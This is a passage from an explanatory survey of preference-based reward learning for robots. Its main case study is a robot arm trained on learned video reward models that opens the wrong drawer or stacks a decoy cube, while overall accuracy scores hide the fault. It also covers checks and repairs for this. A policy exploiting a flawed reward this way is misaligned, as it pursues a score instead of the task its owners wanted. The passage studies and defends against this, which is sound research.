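The experiment doesn't test questions chosen for their information gain. Runs entered the data only because the latest policy had produced them, and the program labelled every new pair. Ten runs of one policy may also be very similar, so thousands of comparisons may repeat the same few questions.

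Relying on the latest policy causes another problem when that policy is good. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for HalfCheetah while a policy trained alongside them, using a program to answer the comparison questions. They then froze each reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. With the number of comparisons held fixed, more training between rounds of questions made the original policy perform better but the new policies perform worse. With more training, nearly all the clips showed good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward then guided untrained policies poorly. The user who skipped pairs of poor runs may have done harm for a similar reason. The network learns from comparisons between two bad runs how a bad run can be improved, even though such comparisons look wasteful. Hatgis-Kessell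 and colleagues ran the same check on their repaired rewards and found that they could reliably train new policies.

### A calm glass of water

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six tasks on small grids and planted a misleading correlation in each. "Offline" means all the runs exist before the method asks for any preference comparisons, so it can choose which runs to ask about but cannot produce new behaviour.

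In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. An agent that goes straight to the goal and stays there ends with calm water, so calm water predicts success, but the water would also calm if the agent stopped anywhere else. In the other three tasks, a clue is usually right during training and unreliable afterwards. For example, most of the keys the agent should fetch are yellow in training but can be any colour in the test. To imitate data from settings where failures are expensive, Chen and colleagues limited low-scoring runs to a tenth of the data.

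The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of runs. It selects the next run to rank by information gain, which a later section explains, using a reward network that represents uncertainty about its weights. The person then compares this run with a few others until its place in the list is clear. For a list of 30 runs, this takes about five comparisons if each one halves the remaining range, and the network's prediction can reduce that number. The run's position then implies how it compares with every other run in the list. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, the person doesn't have to compare A with C.

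Each method received 300 answers, or 600 in the two harder tasks. The table shows the average true return over five repetitions. The p-value is the probability that IMPEC would beat the ordinary method by at least this much if there were no real difference between them.

| Task | Misleading clue | Ordinary method | Information gain alone | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
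| Random obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava with a moving goal | Usual goal position | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetching a key | Yellow | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Going to a door | Upper wall | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC did better on average than the ordinary method in every task, but only one difference was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Information gain alone did worse than the ordinary method in four of the six tasks, and none of its differences was significant. So choosing informative questions was not enough here. The fixed set of runs was probably one limit, because a good question about key colour needs a run with an unusual key, and the set had few of those.

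Chen and colleagues tested which parts of IMPEC mattered by removing parts of it and running each version 25 times. The ordinary method failed 6 times and the full IMPEC failed twice. IMPEC failed 4 times without informed selection, 6 times without the ranked list, and 3 times when only the implied comparisons were left out. The implied comparisons seem to add little, which makes sense because any reward that ranks A above B and B above C already ranks A above C. These counts are too small to establish which parts matter.

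In a separate test, the ordinary method still failed in some runs with 900 answers and became as consistent as IMPEC only with 1,500. More data of the same kind could therefore overcome the false clue, but it took a lot of it. The answers in these experiments contained little noise, and Chen and colleagues warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to noise. Misplacing one run would produce wrong comparisons with many others.

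### Similar failures in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the reaching, feeding and scratching experiments in 2025 or 2026. The closest to a replication is the work on coloured cubes by Hwang and colleagues, who also tested background colour as a false clue. In their training data for a pushing task, the better runs always had a blue background and the worse ones a grey one. With the backgrounds swapped, the ordinary method ranked 23 per cent of pairs correctly, well below chance. On a second pushing task, with a wall in the way, it ranked 11 per cent correctly. Adding stated reasons raised these figures to 79 and 90 per cent.

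People may not need to give a reason for every comparison. When only a quarter of the cube comparisons included a reason, accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours was 78 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the ordinary method.

On a manipulation task left out of the reward's training, Hwang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 across their results between the reward's accuracy and the success of the resulting policies. For the assistive arms, accuracy on familiar data had not predicted behaviour. A useful test apparently has to differ from the training data, which is easy to arrange when the experimenters planted the false clue themselves and much harder when nobody knows what it is.

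Changing the scene can also help during learning. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, used corrections instead of comparisons. In one test, a simulated arm had to avoid a laptop but could ignore a cup right beside it. Dragging the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup. After such corrections, every model they tried learned to avoid the area around both.

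Ngui and colleagues then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. A model that received the arm's position relative to each object now learned nearly the right rule. Two others, which had to infer these relations, avoided too wide an area, and an older method never linked the penalty to the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is unknown whether other people would think to move the laptop.

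## A drawer-opening robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

Each of the assistive arms had its own reward network, which learned one task from exact measurements of the scene. Researchers have since trained much larger reward models that take a video of a robot and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer" and estimate how well the robot carried it out. Engineers can apply such a model to a new task without collecting comparisons for it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CRITICHACK*, 2026) trained simulated robots on the scores of two of these models, Robometer and RoboReward. After training, the robots succeeded more often, but they also opened the wrong drawer more often, and the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem.

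### How the two models learn to score a video

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, built their reward model on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. Robometer takes in an instruction and eight frames of a video. For each frame, it estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Training minimises the sum of three losses, one for each kind of output:

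loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

In a skilled operator's demonstration, the progress target for frame t of T is t/T, so the midpoint of the video counts as half the task. The success target is 1 at the end of the demonstration and 0 well before it. Neither target suits a failed attempt, in which progress may rise and fall again, and paying people to label failures frame by frame would be expensive. Comparisons don't need these labels, because a demonstration can be ranked above a failed attempt at the same task even if nobody knows how far the failed attempt got.

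Robometer compares two videos using a small classifier that takes both as input and outputs the probability that the first is better. Liang and colleagues also tried a version that uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each video a separate score. That version was much worse at ranking failed, mediocre and successful runs, with a rank correlation with the correct order of 0.33, compared with 0.64 for the classifier.

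A program builds most of the comparisons, in three ways. It pairs a successful run with a less successful run of the same task. It pairs videos of two different tasks and keeps one of the two instructions, so that the matching video wins and the other gets a progress target of 0. It also plays part of a demonstration backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and prefers the original. The training data contain 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Only 12,379 of these, just over 1 per cent, come directly from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' attempts at real tasks. (Data borrowed from RoboReward add some more.)

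*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that gives a finished run a score from 1 to 5. The researchers trained it on 45,072 examples, including 7,337 RoboArena runs with human scores. The rest came from collections of successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create failures by cutting some videos short and giving others a new instruction that the robot had not followed. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can serve as a failed attempt to clean the pot.

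Both models have trained real robots successfully. In one test, an arm initially put a bowl on a table in 20 per cent of attempts. After about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer, it succeeded in 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give full marks to runs in which the arm picked up the wrong object.

The reward in the drawer experiment was Robometer's success probability at the last frame, not its preference output. All the outputs share one network, so training on preference comparisons may have influenced the success estimate. But the success output has its own training targets, and people made few of the comparisons, so human comparisons alone cannot explain what went wrong.

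### The middle drawer

A simulated arm faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. It succeeds if it opens the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. Luo and colleagues call a run a wrong-object failure if the arm fails to do this and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

The initial policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, for 5,040 episodes per run. Some copies trained on Robometer's score. The control copies trained on true task completion, which the simulator calculated from how far the middle drawer had opened. Everything else was the same. The researchers tested each resulting policy in 512 simulated episodes, then ran some of them on a physical arm without further training.

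| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. Training on the control reward raised success by 13.9 points, and its small rise in wrong-drawer openings could be due to chance. These figures are averages over five training runs per reward, and wrong-drawer openings increased in all five Robometer runs. Three more runs per reward gave a similar result.

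The success figures overstate Robometer's performance because they count it as a success when the arm opens both drawers. Across all eight Robometer runs, about half of the extra successes also involved pulling the upper drawer further out. The rate of success without pulling the upper drawer further out rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 for the control.

Each figure for the physical arm comes from 120 trials, split among three training runs for the trained policies. The difference in wrong-drawer openings between Robometer and the control was 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25. The rise in success under Robometer is too small to distinguish from chance with this many trials.

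Two other rewards had the same fault. Training on RoboReward raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by 11.6. Luo and colleagues also tried the reward that Liang and colleagues recommend for practice on real robots. It adds up Robometer's progress estimates and treats the task as finished once the success probability passes 0.6. Training on it raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer openings by 11.1. In a related set of drawer runs, the 0.6 test accepted 89 per cent of the wrong-drawer runs but only 73 per cent of the real successes.

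In a second study, with another starting policy and drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared each test episode before and after training. Most of the new wrong-drawer openings came from episodes that had made no progress before training, rather than from former successes. Training turned 189 of these episodes into wrong-drawer openings and 302 into successes. It also turned 45 successes into wrong-drawer openings and 50 wrong-drawer openings into successes.

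### Why the accuracy looked good

A common measure of a reward model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the initial policy's 512 runs, but only 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-drawer runs.

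The two figures are compatible because the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC(success, wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(success, other failure)

Here λ is the share of failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer. This happened in 72 of the 424 failures, so λ is 0.17. The arm made little progress in most of the other 352 failures. Robometer separated successes from those 352 with an AUROC of 0.914, so the weighted average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

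With these proportions, the fault would hardly have shown in the overall AUROC. That would have been about 0.93 if Robometer had ranked every success above every wrong-drawer run, and still about 0.76 if it had ranked every wrong-drawer run above every success. In the study with the second starting policy, Robometer ranked wrong-drawer runs above successes more often than not. The AUROC between the two groups was 0.372 across all the runs, while the overall AUROC was 0.813.

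To test how Robometer's scores depended on the instruction, Luo and colleagues kept the videos and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the average score for successful runs fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so the scores do depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", the runs that opened the top drawer should have scored higher, but they averaged 0.60, while those that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75. RoboReward also scored the middle-drawer runs higher, by a smaller margin. Both models apparently detect that a drawer is opening but don't connect the words "middle" or "top" to a particular drawer.

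Robometer's training may explain this. Videos of two different tasks are usually easy to tell apart because the objects and movements differ, and Liang and colleagues report that Robometer picks the right video in 97.6 per cent of such pairs from new scenes. A model can do well at this without having to distinguish two drawers in the same cabinet.

Lee and colleagues present evidence that seems to favour the accuracy test. They trained policies on reward models of varying quality in three simulated tasks, and the models with smaller errors on held-out runs led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The drawer result is consistent with this, because success rose there too. But a success rate counts an arm that stands still and an arm that opens the wrong drawer as the same failure, even though the difference may matter to the cabinet's owner.

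### Which failures grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial policy and π the new one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's distribution of runs has moved from the old one. A large β keeps the policies close together, which makes the optimisation weak. The best solution has an exact form:

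π(ξ) ∝ π₀(ξ) × exp(R(ξ) / β)

Every run ξ keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The runs can be grouped by outcome, such as "success" or "wrong drawer". The new share of an outcome is then

new share = old share × (average of exp(R/β) within the outcome) / (average of exp(R/β) over all runs)

When β is large, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β, and the fraction becomes approximately

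1 + (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all runs) / β

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the mean of all runs, even if successful runs score higher.

Before training, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 across all runs, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. Successes and wrong-drawer runs both scored far above the overall mean, so training should make both more common. As a rough illustration, if β = 1 and every run gets the mean score of its outcome, successes rise from 17.2 to 23.1 per cent of runs and wrong-drawer runs from 14.1 to 18.4 per cent, while the other failures fall from 68.8 to 58.5 per cent.

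Real training only approximates this solution. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 actual runs to match the reward gained in training, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer openings by 7.2. The actual rises, averaged over eight training runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can only redistribute probability among behaviours the initial policy already showed, whereas training also produces new ones. The comparison of 0.61 with 0.32 was also made after training, so it explains the drawer result but did not predict it.

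Under strong optimisation, by contrast, the highest-scoring episodes come to dominate. Luo and colleagues saw this in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise fed to an otherwise frozen policy. In one training run, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes, and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer would notice such a collapse, but the fault is harder to catch under weak optimisation because the success rate keeps improving.

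The feeding arm in the previous section went wrong where it had hardly any data, but this robot was already opening the wrong drawer in one run out of seven before reinforcement learning began, so penalising unfamiliar behaviour helps little. Luo and colleagues found that the robot opened the wrong drawer more often the further its policy moved from its starting point. Stopping earlier or training more gently therefore only limits how often this happens, and it also makes the robot succeed less often.

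### Two cubes in three layouts

The second task was to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. Here the initial policy had learned from demonstrations, half of which stacked the correct cube and half the decoy. It chose a cube mainly by its position, and swapping the two cubes usually changed which one it stacked.

An arm that takes the cube from one position leaves the other cube behind, so a wrong stack mostly replaces a correct one. The rule therefore now requires comparing the scores of wrong stacks with those of correct stacks, and the mean over all runs no longer matters. Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made from the lower of the two positions, whichever cube was there.

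Luo and colleagues used this to make a prediction for each of three layouts before training:

- With the red cube in the upper position and a nearly red decoy in the lower one, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The rule predicted more wrong stacks, and they rose from 20 to 69 per cent. The control, trained on true success, eliminated them.
- With the same two cubes swapped, correct stacks scored higher, at 0.73 against 0.52. The rule predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to none.
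- In the last layout, the red cube was in the upper position again, but the decoy was nearly red in some episodes and blue in others. The rule predicted no increase, and wrong stacks again fell from 18 per cent to none.

In the swapped layout, success rose above 80 per cent and the wrong stacks disappeared, even though the reward model, the instruction and the two cubes were the same as in the layout that failed. An engineer who tried only the swapped layout would have found nothing wrong. A reward can look sound because of where the objects happen to stand, which is one argument for choosing environments deliberately, as the methods in a later section do.

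Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. In the layout with two decoys, taking the lower cube therefore raised the reward in episodes with a nearly red decoy and lowered it sharply in episodes with a blue one. The policy settled on the upper position in both. As a result, it stopped stacking the nearly red decoy too, although training with that decoy alone had made the problem much worse. Variety in the scenes suppressed the exploit without any change to the reward model. However, the robot may not have learned to recognise the red cube, since learning the right position was enough in both of the successful layouts.

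### A check before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's runs, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a test that an engineer can carry out before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the initial policy on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

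The check compared wrong-object failures with all other runs in the drawer task and with correct stacks in the stacking task. It used between 120 and 512 runs, about a tenth or less of the number used in a single training run. The table lists all nine tests, and its last column shows the percentage of runs with the wrong object before and after training on the reward.

| Task | Reward | Mean, wrong object | Mean, competing runs | Prediction | Wrong object |
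|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14 → 25 |
| Drawer | RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14 → 26 |
| Drawer | Robometer, progress and success | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14 → 25 |
| Drawer, second starting policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17 → 20 |
| Drawer | Robometer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14 → 16 |
| Stacking, red cube in upper position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20 → 69 |
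| Stacking, cubes swapped | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18 → 0 |
| Stacking, two decoys | Robometer | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18 → 0 |
| Stacking, red cube in upper position | Robometer, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20 → 0 |

All nine predictions were correct after allowing for the control's change, since the rise from 14 to 16 per cent was no larger than the control's. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training, all except those for the two drawer tests that used Robometer's ordinary success score. This is a good record, but it covers only two tasks, and several of the tests share a starting policy.

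The labels are the hardest part of the check. A simulator can supply them automatically, and on a physical robot a person can add them by watching videos. When the researchers scored the videos of the initial policy's 120 trials on the physical arm, wrong-drawer runs averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all the trials, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too. But someone has to think of the failure first, and the initial policy has to produce it often enough to measure. The check would probably have missed a spoon behind the head, because so few early runs went there.

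### Putting the other drawers back

If the check rejects a reward, the reward has to change. Robometer was rewarding the arm for moving an object that the instruction did not name, so Luo and colleagues removed that object's movement from the video. After each simulated run, they re-rendered the eight frames that Robometer takes as input, with every unnamed object back where it had started and the arm and middle drawer unchanged. In a wrong-drawer run, the edited frames showed the arm pulling at nothing, and Robometer's mean score fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

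Training on the re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9. Training on true completion gave about the same results. In the stacking layout that had failed, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent, and no wrong stacks remained. On the physical arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, against 24.2 per cent for the ordinary Robometer policies, and both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

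Two control experiments help to explain why this worked. Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back did not help, so the repair did not come from a side effect of rendering. The other control used a simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. In the drawer task, 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer by at least that much, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

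The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names. It also keeps the reward from reflecting side effects. If the arm knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the edited frames would show the vase still standing. Tasks that require the robot to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as an obstacle, would probably need a different approach.

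The experiments covered two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward. The trials on the physical arm covered only the drawer. A different reward model might connect words to objects better than these two did and so avoid this failure.

### The shortage of failed runs

Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on videos in which a robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue more broadly that robot reward models give scores that are too high because they were trained on too few failures of any kind. (Tien and colleagues, who studied the assistive arms, are a different group.) Failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to produce on real hardware, and researchers who want robots to imitate good behaviour usually discard failed attempts.

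They tested three reward models on 723 RoboArena tasks. One was a network trained on successful demonstrations and videos played backwards. Another, GVL, used the general-purpose model GPT-5 to score individual frames. The last was a vision-language model trained to estimate progress. For every pair of runs that a human evaluator had scored differently, they checked whether each reward model ranked the two runs in the same order as the evaluator. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, where guessing would give 0.5. It fell to the low to mid 0.60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for using tools.

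In one of their videos, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models still raised their scores as the lid approached the table. In another, a robot poured some of the nuts outside the plate, and two of the models kept increasing the reward.

Without retraining GVL, Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to its prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little or no difference. Adding pictures from real failed runs improved agreement by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on tool use. Also including a score for each moment of the failed run improved agreement on pouring and tool use by about 10 per cent.

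This only partly supports their argument. The categories differ greatly in size, with 427 pick-and-place tasks against 47 for tool use and 30 for pouring, and the results have no error intervals, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Tool use may also be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to missing failures, such as small movements or a poor camera angle. In response to a similar objection, Tian and colleagues say that people can judge these runs without sensing forces or touch. That is a fair answer on touch, but an evaluator in the same room as the robot could still see more than its cameras recorded. The failure examples came from the same tasks used to test GVL, so the gain is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. They tried the examples only on GVL, not on Robometer or RoboReward.

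Training experiments on those two models give stronger evidence that failures matter. When Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller version of RoboReward without the manufactured failures, its average error on their benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. The error on RoboArena runs barely changed (0.81 to 0.80) because the training data still included real failures from that source. So failures recorded on one type of robot did not teach the model to recognise failures on others. Liang and colleagues found that adding failed runs to Robometer's comparisons raised its rank correlation with the correct order in new scenes from 0.54 to 0.64.

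Yet both models had trained on many failures before they rewarded the wrong drawer. About 140,000 of Robometer's trajectories come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. Many of the failures are slips, drops and noisy movements. RoboReward's relabelling method could in principle produce the missing example, by labelling a video of the middle drawer opening as "open the top drawer", but the finished model still could not tell the two drawers apart. A larger collection of failures would help only if it included pairs of runs that differ in little except which object the robot moved.

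## Why comparisons from one environment can leave the reward undecided

A person can compare only the runs that are possible in the robot's environment. If every lawn in a town borders a playground, a delivery robot has no route that crosses grass and stays away from playgrounds. Its owner's answers then cannot show whether the owner minds the grass or the playgrounds, no matter how many questions the owner answers about routes in that town.

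### What an answer can rule out

With a weighted-sum reward, the difference between the returns of two trajectories is

R(A) − R(B) = w · Φ(A) − w · Φ(B) = w · ψ, where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B)

The feature difference ψ lists how much more of each feature A has than B. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), an early version of CRED, reduces an error-free answer to the sign of w · ψ, which is positive for "A" and negative for "B". Each answer therefore rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. For noisy answers, the Bradley-Terry probability of "A" is 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ)). In both cases, the answer depends on the weights only through the single number w · ψ.

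Now take two candidate lists of weights, w and w′. They give the same probability for every answer to a question if w · ψ = w′ · ψ, or in other words if

(w − w′) · ψ = 0

If w − w′ is orthogonal (at right angles) to every ψ that the environment allows, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of w and w′ by the same factor after each answer. The ratio between them therefore never changes, no matter how many questions the robot asks or how well it chooses them from the same environment.

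Comparisons can determine all the weights only if their feature differences point in as many independent directions as there are weights. Whether they can depends on the environment. Tung and colleagues point out that the same movements can take a robot across different terrain in a different environment, which changes the path's features.

### Two towns

In an invented example, a delivery robot measures three features of a route, all in hundreds of metres: its length, how much of it is on grass and how much is beside a playground. The owner's true weights are −1 for length, 0 for grass and −2 for playgrounds. A rival set is −1 for length, −2 for grass and 0 for playgrounds.

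In the first town all the grass borders playgrounds, so the last two features are always equal. Under both sets of weights, a shortcut of length 3 with 1 unit of grass, and therefore 1 unit of playground, has a return of −5, and a detour of length 4 that avoids both has a return of −4. Both sets therefore give a probability of 0.73 that the owner chooses the detour. They also agree on every other pair of routes, because the two sets of weights differ by (0, 2, −2) and every feature difference in the town has the form (l, g, g), so their dot product is 2g − 2g = 0. Either reward would pass a test on held-out comparisons from this town.

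In the second town, some grass lies away from playgrounds and some playgrounds have no grass.

| Route | Length | Grass | Playground | Return, true reward | Return, rival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | −7 | −3 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0 | −5 | −9 |

The owner prefers B, but a robot with the rival reward takes A and drives past the playground. A robot that averages the two candidate rewards also takes A, because the average weights are −1 for every feature, which gives A a return of −5 and B a return of −7. The first town's answers can establish only that the grass and playground weights add up to −2, not how that penalty is divided between them. The robot chooses correctly in the second town only if it assigns at least three quarters of the penalty to playgrounds.

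A single comparison in the second town nearly settles which reward is correct. The true reward gives "B" a probability of 0.88, and the rival gives it 0.0025. If both rewards were equally likely beforehand, the answer "B" makes the true reward about 356 times as likely as the rival. The owner may answer "A" by mistake, with a probability of 0.12, which would make the rival about 8 times as likely as the true reward. The next section explains how a robot can calculate the value of such a question before asking it.

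In real towns, features that almost always vary together are more common than features that always do. Suppose one lawn in the first town extends 10 metres beyond its playground. A question about that lawn separates the two rewards in principle, but it changes the difference in returns by only 0.2. Even if the two routes were otherwise nearly tied, when such a question is most informative, the robot would need about 1,200 answers on average to reach the odds that one answer gives in the second town. A slight bias in the owner's answers, such as a tendency to pick the route shown on the left, could easily distort such a weak signal.

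### When the ambiguity matters

Some ambiguity does no harm. For instance, doubling all the weights doesn't change the best route in any town. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. If all the rewards that fit the data equally well lead to the same result in the intended use, it doesn't matter which one the robot has learned. By this test, the choice between grass and playgrounds is harmless while the robot stays in the first town, but becomes harmful if it moves to the second.

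Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction for robots that learn from demonstrations. They call ambiguity representational if the rewards produce the same best behaviour in every environment, and experimental if they do so only in the environments tried so far. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to every state creates representational ambiguity. Their proof that an added constant is harmless covers tasks that never end. It would not cover a delivery that ends when the parcel arrives, because a bonus for every step then rewards the robot for arriving late. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal such a bonus, since it raises both returns by the same amount.

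Noise in the answers can remove some of the ambiguity. Doubling the weights in the second town raises the probability of "B" from 0.88 to 0.98, so the rate of mistakes gives information about the size of the weights. If people never made mistakes, comparisons would reveal only the order of the trajectories, which isn't always enough to choose between routes when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a route over a bridge has a return of −2 if the bridge is open and −8 if it is closed, and the bridge is open half the time. Its average return is −5, so an ordinary route is better if its return is −4 and worse if its return is −6. Either way, the ordinary route ranks between the two bridge outcomes, so even a perfect ranking of the three can't show which route is better on average. Skalse and colleagues warn that the information from mistakes depends heavily on people making them in exactly the way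 the formula assumes, and on unlimited data.

Under those ideal conditions, they prove that comparisons of all possible pieces of behaviour fix the reward of every transition that can happen in the environment, but place no limit on the reward of transitions that cannot. This result is for a reward that can take any value on any transition. A weighted sum is more restricted, which helps because what the robot learns about grass in one place also applies to grass elsewhere, though the two-town example shows that this help has limits. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) adds that the way people choose must preserve enough information for unlimited comparisons to recover a reward with equivalent behaviour.

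The natural remedy is to observe the agent in more environments. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. This fits a reward for x alone, but also a reward for x plus a smaller one for y, a square on the way. Moving the walls can distinguish the two. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y must be worth something, and the distances indicate how much. In a simulation, they gave one square of a 10-by-10 maze a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest 0. They tried more than a thousand ways of inferring these values from a single maze, and even the best had an average error of more than 5 on the square it estimated least accurately.

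They also prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely needs few arrangements. To find the most valuable of 100 squares, the experimenter splits them into 50 pairs, has the agent choose one square from each pair, and repeats this with the winners until one is left, which takes seven arrangements. An engineer with a physical robot has far less freedom, but varying the environment still helps. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise argues that seeing a person act in the same state under different dynamics can be crucial for telling plausible rewards apart. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work had inferred rewards from a single fixed environment.

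### Asking a designer to compare reward functions

One way to get more out of a single environment is to ask about behaviour that nobody would choose there. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, supplies the starting point. It treats a hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, gathered in the environment the designer had in mind:

P(designer writes w) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that w produces in training)

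In this formula, β measures how reliably the designer picks rewards that work. A robot can invert the formula with Bayes' rule to get a belief about the true reward. But from a finished reward, the robot can learn only which behaviour the designer considers best in the training environment.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with a program that books flights for a customer called Alice. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward weights until the program picks the right flight from the training list, a non-stop one for 7 dollars. She never notices that her reward ignores whether a flight is overnight, and the program later books a cheap overnight flight. The paper's method would have shown her two reward functions, one that picks a 6-dollar overnight flight from the training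 list and one that picks an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither picks the flight she wants, but choosing the second would have shown that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than the 2-dollar difference in price.

Each query offers a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one that produces the best behaviour. With two candidates, the formula above becomes the Bradley-Terry formula with β as a multiplier, so the designer is comparing two behaviours, each the best according to some reward. A perfectly consistent designer who picks the best of five rewards can give only 5 different answers, whereas a series of pairwise choices can reveal any of the 120 possible orders. In a feature query, the designer instead sets one or a few weights while the computer holds the others fixed, and watches how the behaviour changes. The computer selects both kinds of query by information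 gain.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks. In flight shopping, the program chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In "Chilly World", an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, approaching hot objects and avoiding cold ones. Its features were its distances from the objects. All 20 queries concerned one training environment, and after each query the researchers measured performance in 100 random test environments. A simulated designer answered the queries with exactly the amount of noise that the learning method assumed, which favours the method.

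Larger sets of rewards gave more information at first, but small sets led to better performance in the test environments after as few as five queries. Selecting queries by information gain worked substantially better than selecting them at random, especially in later queries, when a random query rarely reduces the little uncertainty that remains. Feature queries worked well with only one adjustable weight.

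In a further test, the researchers made the true reward depend on combinations of features but had the method assume a plain weighted sum. Its belief about the reward became narrow, but performance in the test environments stayed poor, so a confident belief can still be wrong. When the method allowed for combinations, it could learn hundreds of them from queries about plain weighted sums.

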